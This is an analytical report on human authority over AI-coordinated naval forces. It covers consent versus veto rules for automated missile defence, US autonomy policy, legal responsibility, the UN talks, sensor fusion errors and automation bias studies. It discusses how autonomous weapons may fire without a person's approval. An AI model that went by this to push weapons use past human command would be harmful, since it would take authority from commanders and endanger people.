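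Separate orders govern the use of weapons. Rules of engagement set out when forces may use force. Within those rules, an air defence commander issues weapons control orders, which set how sure a crew must be before it fires:

- **Weapons free:** crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly.
- **Weapons tight:** crews may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile.
- **Weapons hold:** crews may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

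An object that doesn't answer an IFF query could be a target under the first order, but the lack of a reply wouldn't be enough evidence under the second. Changing the order therefore changes the evidence needed for every later shot in the area, including any that software starts.

A group commander can't approve everything in a fast air battle, so the US Navy uses command by negation. The air defence commander acts on standing guidance and reports each action, which goes ahead unless the group commander forbids it. The arrangement works when the group commander is listening, understands the report and has time to object.

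Mission command applies a similar idea to whole operations. A superior sets the intent, the acceptable risk and the desired result, then leaves the method to subordinates. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) trace mission command to the Prussian army and say it depends on mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative. Many Western forces have adopted it, though they practise it differently. In the earlier example of the delayed convoy, mission command would let the captain postpone the search and report the change.

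### Why one level of automation is too coarse

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, described ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. In the version that engineers now usually cite, the levels are:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
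5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it goes ahead.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

If the person does nothing, the machine does not act at level 5 (consent) but does act at level 6 (veto). Military writers often use three looser categories, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) applies to weapons. With a human "in the loop", a person selects the target. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can select targets, but a person can watch and stop it. With a human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets without further intervention.

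Sheridan returned to the subject in 2000 with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. They proposed that designers choose these levels by considering how automation affects people's workload, awareness and skills, how reliable it is, and how much harm a mistake could do.

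The Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability shows why the stages matter. Its software builds the track and applies the identification rules with almost no human help, and an officer then approves any engagement it recommends. Calling the whole system "level 5" because of that approval would hide how the officer came to believe the object was hostile. The officer may approve the engagement without having had any part in identifying the object, which is the most important judgement.

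In 2012 the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to stop organising the development of autonomous systems around levels of autonomy. The board thought the levels drew attention to the computer and away from how people and computers share the work. The levels are still useful for describing one decision at one moment, such as whether a ship fires by default.

Sheridan and Verplank's scale includes only one person, which makes it harder to apply to a network. Suppose the group commander approves a new plan that moves a frigate from escort to search. This is level 5 for the commander, but the frigate's captain receives an order without having had any part in the approval. A designer who reports that the system "keeps a human in the loop" still has to explain which human, and what information that person could see.

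### Five decisions in a networked force

The table shows one way to divide five decisions aboard a crewed ship or aircraft under a group commander's tactical control. Most of it follows existing practice. The row on task assignment by software is a proposal because the practice is still experimental.

| Function | Who proposes | Who decides | Who may veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the craft | Crew and navigation software | Captain or pilot | Nobody outside the craft in an emergency |
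| Sensor tasking | Network software | The craft's combat system, within limits set by the captain or pilot | Captain, pilot or watch officer |
| Radio emissions | Communications staff and planning software | Group commander | Captain or pilot, if silence would endanger the craft |
| Task assignment | Coordinating software | Commander with tactical control | Captain or pilot, if the task is unsafe or unlawful |
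| Weapons release | Combat system or network software | Captain, pilot or an officer with delegated authority, within the weapons control order | Air defence commander, except in self-defence |

Software can safely make more of the decisions about sensors because most are easy to reverse. If it points a radar at an empty patch of sky, the ship loses a fraction of a second of radar time. Weapons release is at the other extreme, since nobody can undo a missile strike.

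The rows can also conflict. A request for a radar search is sensor tasking, but it also requires the ship to transmit, which may reveal the whole group's position. If software can assign the search but only the commander can end radio silence, the commander's authority has to take precedence. Similarly, an order to "deal with" an approaching boat is task assignment, but if the ship has only one way to do it, assigning the task also determines how the ship will act. Designers need to classify a task by everything it would cause a ship to do, or software will acquire powers that nobody meant to give it.

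### Fifteen seconds to decide

Suppose an anti-ship missile is flying towards a supply ship at 300 metres per second. The network detects it 30 kilometres from the ship, so it will hit in 100 seconds. A destroyer about 20 kilometres from the supply ship is in the best position to shoot it down.

| Step | Time needed | Time since detection |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the object | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
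| Pass data across the network | 10 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Compute the engagement | 5 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Let a person decide | 15 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Interceptor's flight | 30 seconds | 100 seconds |

The officer has 15 seconds only if the interceptor can arrive just as the missile reaches the supply ship. Stopping the missile 2 kilometres from the ship would leave the officer about 8 seconds. If the missile flew at 600 metres per second, it would arrive after 50 seconds. The other steps take 85 seconds, so removing the officer wouldn't save the ship. Only a faster process, a closer interceptor or earlier detection would help.

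Under a consent rule, the destroyer fires only if the officer approves by the 70th second, while under a veto rule it fires at the 70th second unless the officer stops it. The officer has the same 15 seconds either way, so choosing between the rules means deciding what the destroyer should do if the officer runs out of time.

Suppose this alarm sounds 100 times, 90 times for a real missile and 10 times for a friendly aircraft. In 60% of each kind of case, the officer makes the right decision in time, and in the rest the officer makes no decision. Under the consent rule, the destroyer fails to fire at 36 real missiles. Under the veto rule, it fires at every real missile but also at 4 friendly aircraft. If only 10 of the 100 alarms were for real missiles, the destroyer would fail to fire at 4 missiles under the consent rule and would fire at 36 friendly aircraft under the veto rule.

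A quicker officer would reduce both kinds of mistake without changing which rule is better. The better rule depends on how often the alarms are real and how the harms compare. If firing at a friendly aircraft is ten times as bad as failing to fire at a missile, the consent rule does less harm even when 90% of alarms are real, 36 units compared with 40. If the supply ship has good defences of its own, an unanswered missile does less harm on average, so the case for consent is stronger.

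This calculation assumes that officers judge equally well under both rules, but they may not. An officer who knows that the ship will fire without approval might watch less closely, and one who has approved fifty correct recommendations might approve the next without reading it. Measuring the difference would require testing the same crews under both rules, with some unexpected false alarms.

If the destroyer can abort its interceptor in flight, a veto that arrives ten seconds late could still prevent a disaster, whereas an approval that late would be useless. The destroyer might therefore fire at the 70th second and leave the officer some of the next 30 seconds to abort the interceptor. This would use up interceptors and require a reliable connection to them.

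The more useful human decision often comes before the alarm. A captain can set the speeds, heights, directions and areas for which automatic defence may operate, and switch it off when friendly aircraft are due to return. Crews already do something like this with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can track and fire at incoming missiles by itself once the crew has put it in automatic mode. The captain can then consider a type of situation carefully but no longer judges each case, so an object that fits the settings but isn't a missile could be fired on.

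### Commanding machines or approving their plans

The Mosaic proposal described earlier would combine human command with machine control, and there is a good case for this division. Commanders have never controlled their forces in detail. An admiral doesn't steer each ship, and a captain doesn't aim each radar beam. A person who insists on approving every assignment may slow the force without improving its decisions.

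Critics reply that the commander may become an approver who can't judge what the software proposes. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) review several reasons for this concern about decision-support software in *Stop Saying "AI"*. How a system presents options can influence which one people choose. People may also trust a computer's suggestion too readily (automation bias) or prefer acting to waiting (action bias). These effects can occur even when the software doesn't control a weapon.

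The trials give the critics some support. Players in the Mosaic wargames readily accepted plans from a simple program, and the US Army War College team took 30 minutes to notice that its AI plan ignored resource limits. That is 120 times as long as the officer has in the missile example. Planning a campaign and checking a single shot are different tasks, but the comparison suggests that a last-second approval is unlikely to catch a subtle error.

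The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An officer who has eight seconds to approve a shot could similarly protect those who designed and bought the system from blame.

Many campaigners want "meaningful human control" over weapons, a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 introduced into the debate in 2013. Hepworth and colleagues argue that armed forces should aim instead for "meaningful human command", because meaningful human control assumes limited autonomy and close supervision. In the Australian doctrine they cite, command consists of responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, while control is a narrower authority over part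 of what a subordinate organisation does. They argue that people should move from control to command as machines become more capable.

That criticism applies to a version of meaningful human control in which a person supervises each action, but not to every version. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions that don't require anyone to steer or to approve each shot. Under their "tracking" condition, the system has to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Under their "tracing" condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system has to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects.

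By this test, a captain who understands the settings of an automatic defence system and can turn it off may have more meaningful control than an officer who approves each shot without understanding the evidence. The system would still fail the tracking condition if it couldn't respond to something that matters, such as a pilot's distress call. The philosophers' account of control is therefore close to what Hepworth and colleagues want from command.

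Mission command is difficult to apply to machines because it relies on things a human subordinate can do, such as asking what an order is for and noticing when that reason no longer holds. A human can also be punished for ignoring the order. Hepworth and colleagues recognise that machines meet several of the principles of mission command only in some contexts. Trust between a captain and an admiral rests partly on shared experience and professional duty, whereas trust in software has to come from testing, and results from one set of conditions may be of little use in predicting how the software will behave in another.

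The disagreement is sharpest for fast decisions. When a group commander has ten minutes to decide whether a destroyer should escort or search, a good display can show the main alternatives, their assumptions and each captain's view, so the commander's consent involves real judgement. With only ten seconds, people need to exercise that judgement beforehand, when they set the limits the software must obey, and somebody has to review those limits when the situation changes.

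US doctrine appears to be moving towards giving machines more initiative. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in June 2026, describes a doctrine revision that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and raises the possibility of fully autonomous systems if the speed of war requires them. It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both accounts can be true if the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes the future, but humans may not stay in the loop for all such decisions.

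Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, also expects AI to choose targets one day. He said people would first need confidence that it would deliver violence only where they intended, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). That confidence is hard to establish for a network whose members and software keep changing.

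### When a captain refuses a task

In the earlier three-craft example, the best plan sent the destroyer to search and the frigate to escort the carrier. Suppose the destroyer's captain refuses because the search area includes poorly charted shallow water. Whether the refusal is disobedience depends on who gave the task. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals. By that definition, software is not part of the chain, and a task it assigns becomes an order only when a commander with the right authority adopts it.

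The commander could adopt each task separately or authorise a whole class of tasks in advance. Either way, the captain needs to know whether a task is an order or a suggestion, because the captain has discretion to decline a suggestion, but disobeying a lawful order can be a crime. Each task should therefore name the commander responsible for it and state the limits of that commander's authority.

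The captain knows the ship, but the refusal here would pass the search to the frigate, which is poorly suited to it. If software recalculates the plan and sends out the new tasks automatically, the destroyer's captain has in effect moved the frigate without any authority over it. The refusal and its consequences should therefore go to the group commander, who knows the rest of the plan. The commander might accept the refusal, choose a safer search area or order the destroyer to continue.

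In a useful reply, the captain would also distinguish between a task the ship cannot do and one it should not do. If a sonar is broken, for example, the software should correct its scores, but if the captain thinks the whole search is pointless, a person needs to consider that objection. The commander may never hear it if the system treats both replies as a lack of availability. Recording every refusal as poor performance would teach captains to accept doubtful tasks.

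Command by negation would be risky if designers applied it to the captain's reply. A crew fighting a fire might miss a new search task, and the network would treat the silence as acceptance. Other ships would then depend on a search that nobody had started. For tasks that matter to other craft, the network should wait for a reply and treat a missing one as a warning.

### When a staff plans with forces it doesn't command

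Software can also lead a staff to make plans beyond its authority. An air staff might ask the software for a way to protect an airstrike, and the best plan might need a Navy ship to jam a radar, a satellite to watch a different area and a cyber unit to disable a communications relay. The staff can put all three in the plan but has no authority to order any of them, because each belongs to another commander, who may need it for something else.

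US forces deal with this through support relationships, in which a higher commander names one commander as supported and others as supporting. The supported commander asks for an effect at a particular time and place, and the supporting commander generally decides how to provide it. According to NDTV, the revised targeting doctrine makes commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their areas, whatever automated tools they use. An air commander may therefore answer for the timing of an effect that depends on a ship under another commander.

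Software that ignores approvals will overrate plans that rely on outside units. If three outside units each have an 80% chance of getting permission in time, and the decisions are independent, the chance that all three get it is about 51%. A slightly weaker plan that uses the air commander's own aircraft could be the better choice. The planning tool should show who owns each unit, whose permission the plan needs and how long that permission usually takes.

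This is a practical issue in the Air Force's planning sprints, because some of the problems combined aircraft with ships, space and cyber capabilities. A tactically valid plan can still need several telephone calls before anyone can carry it out. Including those calls in the software's planning time would measure its speed more fairly.

### What the law already covers

Command responsibility fits machines badly, though it is an obvious basis for holding a person responsible for what a machine does. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes military commanders criminally responsible for certain crimes by forces under their effective control. It applies if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The United States isn't a party to the treaty, but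 customary international law contains a similar principle.

This rule applies only if someone under the commander committed a crime. Software can't form criminal intent or stand trial, so its mistake doesn't count as that crime. A prosecutor would have to examine what people did. A commander who kept using a tool after learning that it classified hospital ships as warships could be responsible for that choice. One who made an honest and reasonable mistake generally wouldn't be guilty of a war crime.

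A state can be responsible for what its armed forces do even when no individual has committed a crime. Armed forces can also discipline people on much weaker grounds than a criminal court would need to convict them. The US Navy often removes captains without a trial because of a "loss of confidence", so a captain can face serious legal consequences even if they have committed no crime.

The law of the sea assumes that a warship has a human commander. Under Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must:

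- belong to a state's armed forces;
- carry external marks of its nationality;
- be under the command of a commissioned officer whose name appears in the service list;
- have a crew under regular armed forces discipline.

A destroyer with a captain and crew meets these conditions even if it receives tasks through a network. An uncrewed vessel is harder to classify. Some lawyers read "manned by a crew" as requiring people aboard, while others think remote operators are enough. The Navy's USV divisions supply a commissioned commander and sailors under military discipline, which fits the second reading well. It is less clear who has authority when the vessel loses its link to them.

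Classification as a warship matters because the law of naval warfare traditionally allows only warships to attack enemy ships at sea. It matters less for immunity from other countries' courts and police, since government ships on non-commercial service also have it. Uncrewed Corsairs struck an Iranian naval base in July 2026. A boat on a one-way attack like that may count as a weapon, like a torpedo, in which case it doesn't need to be a warship.

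The wording can be broader for aircraft. A 2009 manual on air and missile warfare, written by experts convened by Harvard University, defines military aircraft to include those controlled, manned or preprogrammed by a crew under military discipline. The manual isn't a treaty, but its definition fits an uncrewed jet because the crew doesn't have to be on board.

### US Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that people don't have to control a weapon manually, but they do have to make broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. It also explains that US policy doesn't ban lethal autonomous weapons.

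The US government has defended "appropriate" as a flexible term that can fit different weapons and situations. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive is unclear about what level is appropriate and who decides. Flexibility is reasonable for a policy that covers both torpedoes and missile defences. But in the missile example, two officers could disagree about whether eight seconds allows appropriate judgement, and the directive wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

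Its definitions do distinguish an operator's consent from an operator's veto. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only a target or specific group of targets that an operator has selected. The group must be a particular one, such as a certain flotilla, and not "all boats of this type". An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets itself, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A destroyer that fires only after an officer approves the target is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, while one that fires unless the officer objects is using an autonomous weapon.

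Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A Department of Defense directive exempts supervised systems that defend crewed craft against urgent or overwhelming attacks, provided they target only materiel (equipment). The exemption covers both onboard and networked defence. It appears to allow the destroyer to protect the supply ship under a veto rule without the senior review, though ordinary testing and legal review still apply. The directive doesn't specify how "materiel" applies to an aircraft with people in it, the target for which a mistake would be most serious.

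The directive excludes unarmed craft and systems that aren't weapon systems, so coordinating software can fall outside it. It probably doesn't cover software that chooses which destroyer should search for a submarine, and it may not cover a headquarters tool that recommends targets without connecting to a weapon. The directive applies if the same software becomes part of a weapon system and ranks its targets. The boundary may depend on how engineers connect two programs, even though the officer who receives the recommendation sees the same screen.

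In June 2026, White House memorandum NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The update has to respect the chain of command, and commanders remain accountable. No revised version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to US policy. The Pentagon must notify Congress of any change within 30 days.

In a letter to the defence secretary on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed revision of the policy could weaken testing and lead to friendly fire. He asked how the new version would prevent accidents that start with targeting recommendations from AI. His question concerns the stage before anyone selects a weapon, where the current policy is least clear. A quick revision wouldn't necessarily weaken the policy, however, and could also close this gap.

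### The 2026 talks on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026 the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a two-year process to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that government experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

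Nearly 100 states pushed for binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a proposal. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. It called the outcome of the talks a missed opportunity.

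Hepworth and colleagues note that the experts have already moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Governments may find this wording easier to accept because it allows different arrangements, but they could agree on it and still disagree about almost every actual weapon. Definitions can create the same difficulty. China supported a ban in 2018, but Hepworth and colleagues consider its criteria for defining the banned weapons implausible.

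Existing humanitarian law applies without a new treaty. It requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The treaty talks concern weapons that select and engage targets, so even a binding agreement might not cover a program that decides which ships go where. Wood and colleagues argue that decision-support tools and autonomous weapons raise different problems and that rules should name the particular system. For AI-coordinated networks, this would mean rules about assigning tasks as well as firing weapons.

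### Who answers when a network makes a mistake?

Suppose the object approaching the supply ship was really a civilian jet, and the destroyer shot it down. The state answers for the conduct of its armed forces. The captain answers for how the destroyer used its weapons, and the air defence commander answers for the weapons control order. These responsibilities overlap, and the captain remains responsible even if another ship supplied the data.

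Deciding how much blame each person deserves is harder, because several small failures can together cause a death that none would have caused alone. An operator on a second ship may have entered an identification rule that was too broad. A supplier may have trained a classifier on too few civilian jets. A programme office may have accepted the classifier after testing it only in good weather, and a commander may have set a short deadline for approvals. The officer who pressed the button could have acted reasonably on false information, which is also an issue in judging the Gettysburg's captain.

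Developers have clear duties, though these don't always lead to liability in court. A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 makes software teams fully accountable for the security, functionality and integrity of AI-generated code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must review and approve any safety-critical change generated by AI. This review could catch a coding error, but it might miss a bad identification rule that the code carries out correctly.

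American law can also protect a military supplier from claims over a faulty design. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which arose from the death of a Marine helicopter pilot, the Supreme Court set three conditions for this protection. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have met them, and the supplier must have warned the government about dangers that only the supplier knew of. If an AI model changes with each update, the parties could argue for years about what counts as a precise specification.

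The government is also taking more control over software after delivery. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that a company can't disable an AI system that forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would stop a supplier from switching off a ship's defences during a battle. But if the supplier reports a dangerous fault and the government keeps using the system, the government takes on more of the responsibility for the next accident.

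Someone also has to look for faults after deployment. For a report published in October 2026, GAO surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools for target recognition and tactical decisions. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and ten can't represent the more than 300 under way. Still, unless someone is assigned to monitor a classifier, no one is clearly responsible for noticing if it starts to mistake civilian jets for missiles.

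Investigators could resolve more of this if the network kept a full record. It would need to include the software version, the measurements behind the track, the identification rules, the weights in the plan and the names of the people who approved each of these. It would also need to include what the display showed the officer during those 15 seconds and any warning it left out. If the only surviving record is the officer's approval, the investigation will probably focus only on the officer.

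## Does the network help crews understand what is happening?

A network usually gives a crew a fuller and more accurate picture than its own sensors could, but it is less certain that the crew understands the situation better. In experiments, software often reduces the work of tracking many objects, but people can lose track of details and follow wrong advice. The picture can also look more certain than it is, because the same sensor report may reach a ship by two routes and the software may count it twice.

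### Noticing, understanding and predicting

Researchers call a person's grasp of events situational awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses a definition that the engineer Mica Endsley published in 1988, which has three levels:

1. **Perception:** An officer notices a new track 40 kilometres away, moving at 150 metres per second.
2. **Comprehension:** The officer realises that the object is outside the civilian airways and heading for a supply ship.
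3. **Projection:** The officer foresees that it will reach the supply ship in about four and a half minutes, before a helicopter on deck can get clear.

A network helps most directly with perception because it supplies tracks from beyond the ship's horizon. Software can also support comprehension by comparing a track with known air routes, and projection by plotting its likely course. But an officer who sees every track on the screen may still fail to understand what one of them means.

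### Three ways to measure awareness

One way to measure operators' understanding is to freeze a simulation without warning and question them, as Xu and colleagues did with their drone pilots. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Tristan Endsley and Clark, 2025) used this method with 31 people on a simulated flight task. The participants watched dials, answered radio calls, kept fuel tanks at the right level and took over when the autopilot failed.

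The researchers froze the 24-minute simulation twelve times and asked 18 yes-or-no questions each time, six each on perception, comprehension and projection. They might ask whether a pump was on, whether a tank was filling, or whether it would fall below its limit within 30 seconds. Someone who guessed would get about nine right, so only scores well above nine are evidence of awareness.

Researchers can't freeze a real battle to ask questions, so some ask people to rate their own awareness afterwards. But an officer who never noticed a missile doesn't know to give a low rating. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) cite a comparison in which freeze questions measured what people knew, while ratings were closer to how confident they felt (*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*).

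Their own experiment shows another problem with ratings. Eighteen people monitored a simulated self-driving car or an autonomous drone while up to three other vehicles converged on it. With only screens to go by, their average awareness score was 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone. This standard score adds people's ratings of their understanding and available attention, then subtracts their ratings of how demanding the situation was. Higher demand lowered the drone score by 5.6 points and lower understanding lowered it by 2.1, while higher attention ratings raised it by 2.4. The drone score was therefore lower mostly because people found the task more demanding, and much less because they understood it worse.

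The third method is to infer awareness from physiological measurements. Smith and colleagues recorded participants' heartbeat, breathing, skin response, brain activity and eye movements, then tried to predict their answers to the freeze questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the predictions scored 0.36 for total awareness, 0.26 for projection, 0.14 for perception and 0.00 for comprehension. An eye tracker can record that a pilot looked at a warning, but the measurements in this study did not predict whether participants understood the situation.

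### Why a shared display isn't shared understanding

Team awareness means that each member knows what their own job requires. Shared awareness means that members have the same understanding of the things they all need to know. For example, an air defence commander, a destroyer's captain and a helicopter pilot may all need to know the helicopter's route back to its ship. If the commander changes the route and tells only the captain, the commander and captain have shared awareness, but the team lacks team awareness because the pilot doesn't know the new route.

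A shared display gives people access to the same data, but it can't guarantee either kind of awareness, which can fail at each of Endsley's levels. The captain may have filtered slow aircraft off the screen and never see the helicopter. The captain and the commander may both see an unidentified track descending, but one may think the aircraft is landing while the other thinks it is attacking. Or both may recognise an attack, but each may expect the other's ship to deal with it.

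The National Academies committee recommends displays that show users how the information they see affects other people's jobs. For example, an air planner could switch on a view of what bad weather will do to an army unit's supply vehicles, then switch it off to avoid clutter. Such displays matter most for teams that form quickly for one task, whose members may use different terms, hold different security clearances and know little about one another's abilities.

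Software makes mismatches more likely because it works from different information than the crew does. It may have radar data that the captain has never seen, while the captain may have heard over the radio that a fishing fleet is leaving port. If the software then recommends treating a cluster of small boats as a threat, the captain needs to find out whether it has better evidence or just lacks the report about the fishing fleet.

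### How several reports become one track

Software usually combines reports in four steps:

1. It converts them to the same time and coordinates. If a radar measured an aircraft's position two seconds ago and the aircraft flies at 250 metres per second, the software moves the estimate 500 metres along its course.
2. It decides whether a new report belongs to an existing track. It compares the gap between them with the errors it expects and rejects any report outside a limit, called a gate.
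3. It updates the track's position, giving more weight to the more certain information.
4. It calculates how uncertain the new position is.

Engineers usually express uncertainty as variance, the square of the typical error. Suppose two patrol aircraft estimate how far north a ship is, each with a typical error of 2 kilometres, or a variance of 4. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, as with the two radars described earlier. The average of the two estimates then has a variance of (4 + 4)/4 = 2, or a typical error of about 1.4 kilometres.

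### Counting the same report twice

Suppose the second estimate is really the first one, relayed by a command post under a new track number. Averaging a number with itself gives the same number, so the true variance stays at 4, but software that assumes the estimates are independent will display a variance of 2.

This false confidence can grow with each exchange. If the first aircraft sends out its "improved" estimate and receives it back as new information, the displayed variance falls to 1. After another round it falls to 0.5, even though no sensor has observed the ship again. The display now shows a typical error of 0.7 kilometres, while the true typical error is still 2 kilometres.

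A track variance that is too low can make the software reject good data. Suppose a patrol boat's radar, with a typical error of 0.5 kilometres, places the ship 3 kilometres north of the track. If the track's variance were correctly set at 4, the software would expect a typical gap of √(4 + 0.25), or about 2.1 kilometres, and would accept the report. With the false variance of 0.5, it expects a gap of only about 0.9 kilometres. The actual gap is about 3.5 times that, so software using a common cutoff of three times the expected gap would reject the report. It may then start a second track, and crews would see two ships instead of one.

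Double counting can also distort the estimate of what an object is. Suppose a classifier is four times as likely to report "hostile" for a hostile object as for a harmless one. If the chances are even beforehand, one such report raises the probability that the object is hostile to 80%. Software that counts the report three times will raise the probability to more than 98%. Officers on three ships might then take their matching displays as confirmation, although all three displays depend on one classifier.

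Careful record-keeping prevents much of this double counting. CEC shares original radar measurements, so its software can count each one only once. Link 16 normally makes one unit responsible for reporting each track, usually the one with the best data. The risk is greater when a track passes from one network to another without the record of its sources, or when an ally withholds that record to protect a secret sensor. Connecting more networks gives crews more data, but it also creates more ways for old data to return and be mistaken for new.

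### The cautious way to combine estimates

In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published covariance intersection, a method for combining estimates whose errors may be related in an unknown way. For two estimates of one quantity, with variances P₁ and P₂, the combined variance P is given by

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. The software usually chooses the weight that makes the final uncertainty smallest. For two estimates with a variance of 4, every choice of ω gives 4, so a relayed copy can't create false confidence. If each input's stated uncertainty is large enough to cover its true error, the result will also be safe, however the errors are related.

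The drawback is that the method also ignores genuine confirmation. If the two patrol aircraft made independent estimates, the average has a true variance of 2, but the display still shows 4. The position is just as good, but the crew sees it as less certain than it is.

The method is more useful in two dimensions, where sensors can have different strengths. In this example, one sensor is accurate from east to west and the other from north to south:

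| | East–west variance | North–south variance |
|---|---|---|
| First sensor | 1 | 16 |
| Second sensor | 16 | 1 |
| Combined as independent | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Combined by covariance intersection | 1.88 | 1.88 |

With covariance intersection, a helicopter looking for the object would have to search about half the area that either sensor alone would leave, but twice the area that ordinary fusion would leave if the sensors were known to be independent. The extra searching could be a serious problem for a crew short of fuel, so it makes sense to use ordinary fusion when the reports are known from the records to be independent, and covariance intersection otherwise.

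Covariance intersection can't correct a bad input. If another node has already counted a report twice and sent out a variance of 2 instead of 4, the method will use the 2 as if it were correct. A misaligned radar causes the same kind of problem.

### Losing awareness while software does the work

Even a perfect track doesn't help an officer who has stopped paying attention. The National Academies report describes a conundrum in which more reliable automation makes the people overseeing it less likely to have the information they need to take over. They monitor it less closely, it may give them little feedback, and they are less engaged than when they did the work themselves. Automation also frees them to do other jobs, which distract them further.

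The danger is greatest when a person suddenly has to step in. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) found in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* that unsafe actions by people controlling autonomous ships were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. An operator who takes over to avoid a collision has to work out where the other ships are, what the software was trying to do and why it stopped, while the ship keeps moving.

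Rare alarms are a particular problem because people are most likely to miss events that are unexpected, inconspicuous and away from where they are looking. A clear explanation on the screen doesn't help until the operator looks at it. Wang and colleagues tried attracting attention through touch, with a vest that vibrated to show the direction of a hazard. For drones, vibrations on the chest or abdomen also showed whether the hazard was above or below.

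Adding the vest to the screens raised people's awareness scores by 0.80 standard deviations, a large effect. Workload didn't increase significantly, but the study was too small to rule out an increase. A sound also warned participants at the start of every hazard, so the experiment didn't test whether they would notice a rare event after hours of quiet. The simulator supplied the hazards' exact positions, whereas a vest on a real ship would be only as reliable as the network's tracks.

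Crews can also occasionally do some of the work by hand. In the studies that the National Academies committee reviewed, periods of manual control kept people more engaged and helped them retain their skills. A watch team could, for example, identify every tenth track itself before looking at the software's answer. This would take time but would show the captain whether the team could still do the job.

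### When people follow wrong advice

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily, makes a person a less independent check on software than is commonly assumed. According to the National Academies report, people often anchor on the recommendation and then look for information that supports or contradicts it. In the older studies it cites, people were 30–60% more likely to make an error when the software gave wrong advice than when they had no advice.

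The way software presents its advice also affects which option crews choose. In a 2021 helicopter study by Friesen and colleagues, described by the committee, pilots tended to follow a specific recommended route even when a better one would have saved fuel and time. They were more likely to choose the best route when the display showed the constraints and several possible paths. Before recommending a plan, a commander's planning tool could likewise show which areas are closed and how far each ship can travel.

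*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The two groups were similar in age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly chose whether the advice was right.

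In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. When the AI was wrong, the chance of following it was about 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, background in AI and skill at the task.

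Training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't prove it. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% correct during practice, while the public got 52%, which is close to guessing. The adjustment should remove some of that advantage, but people who choose a military academy may differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure.

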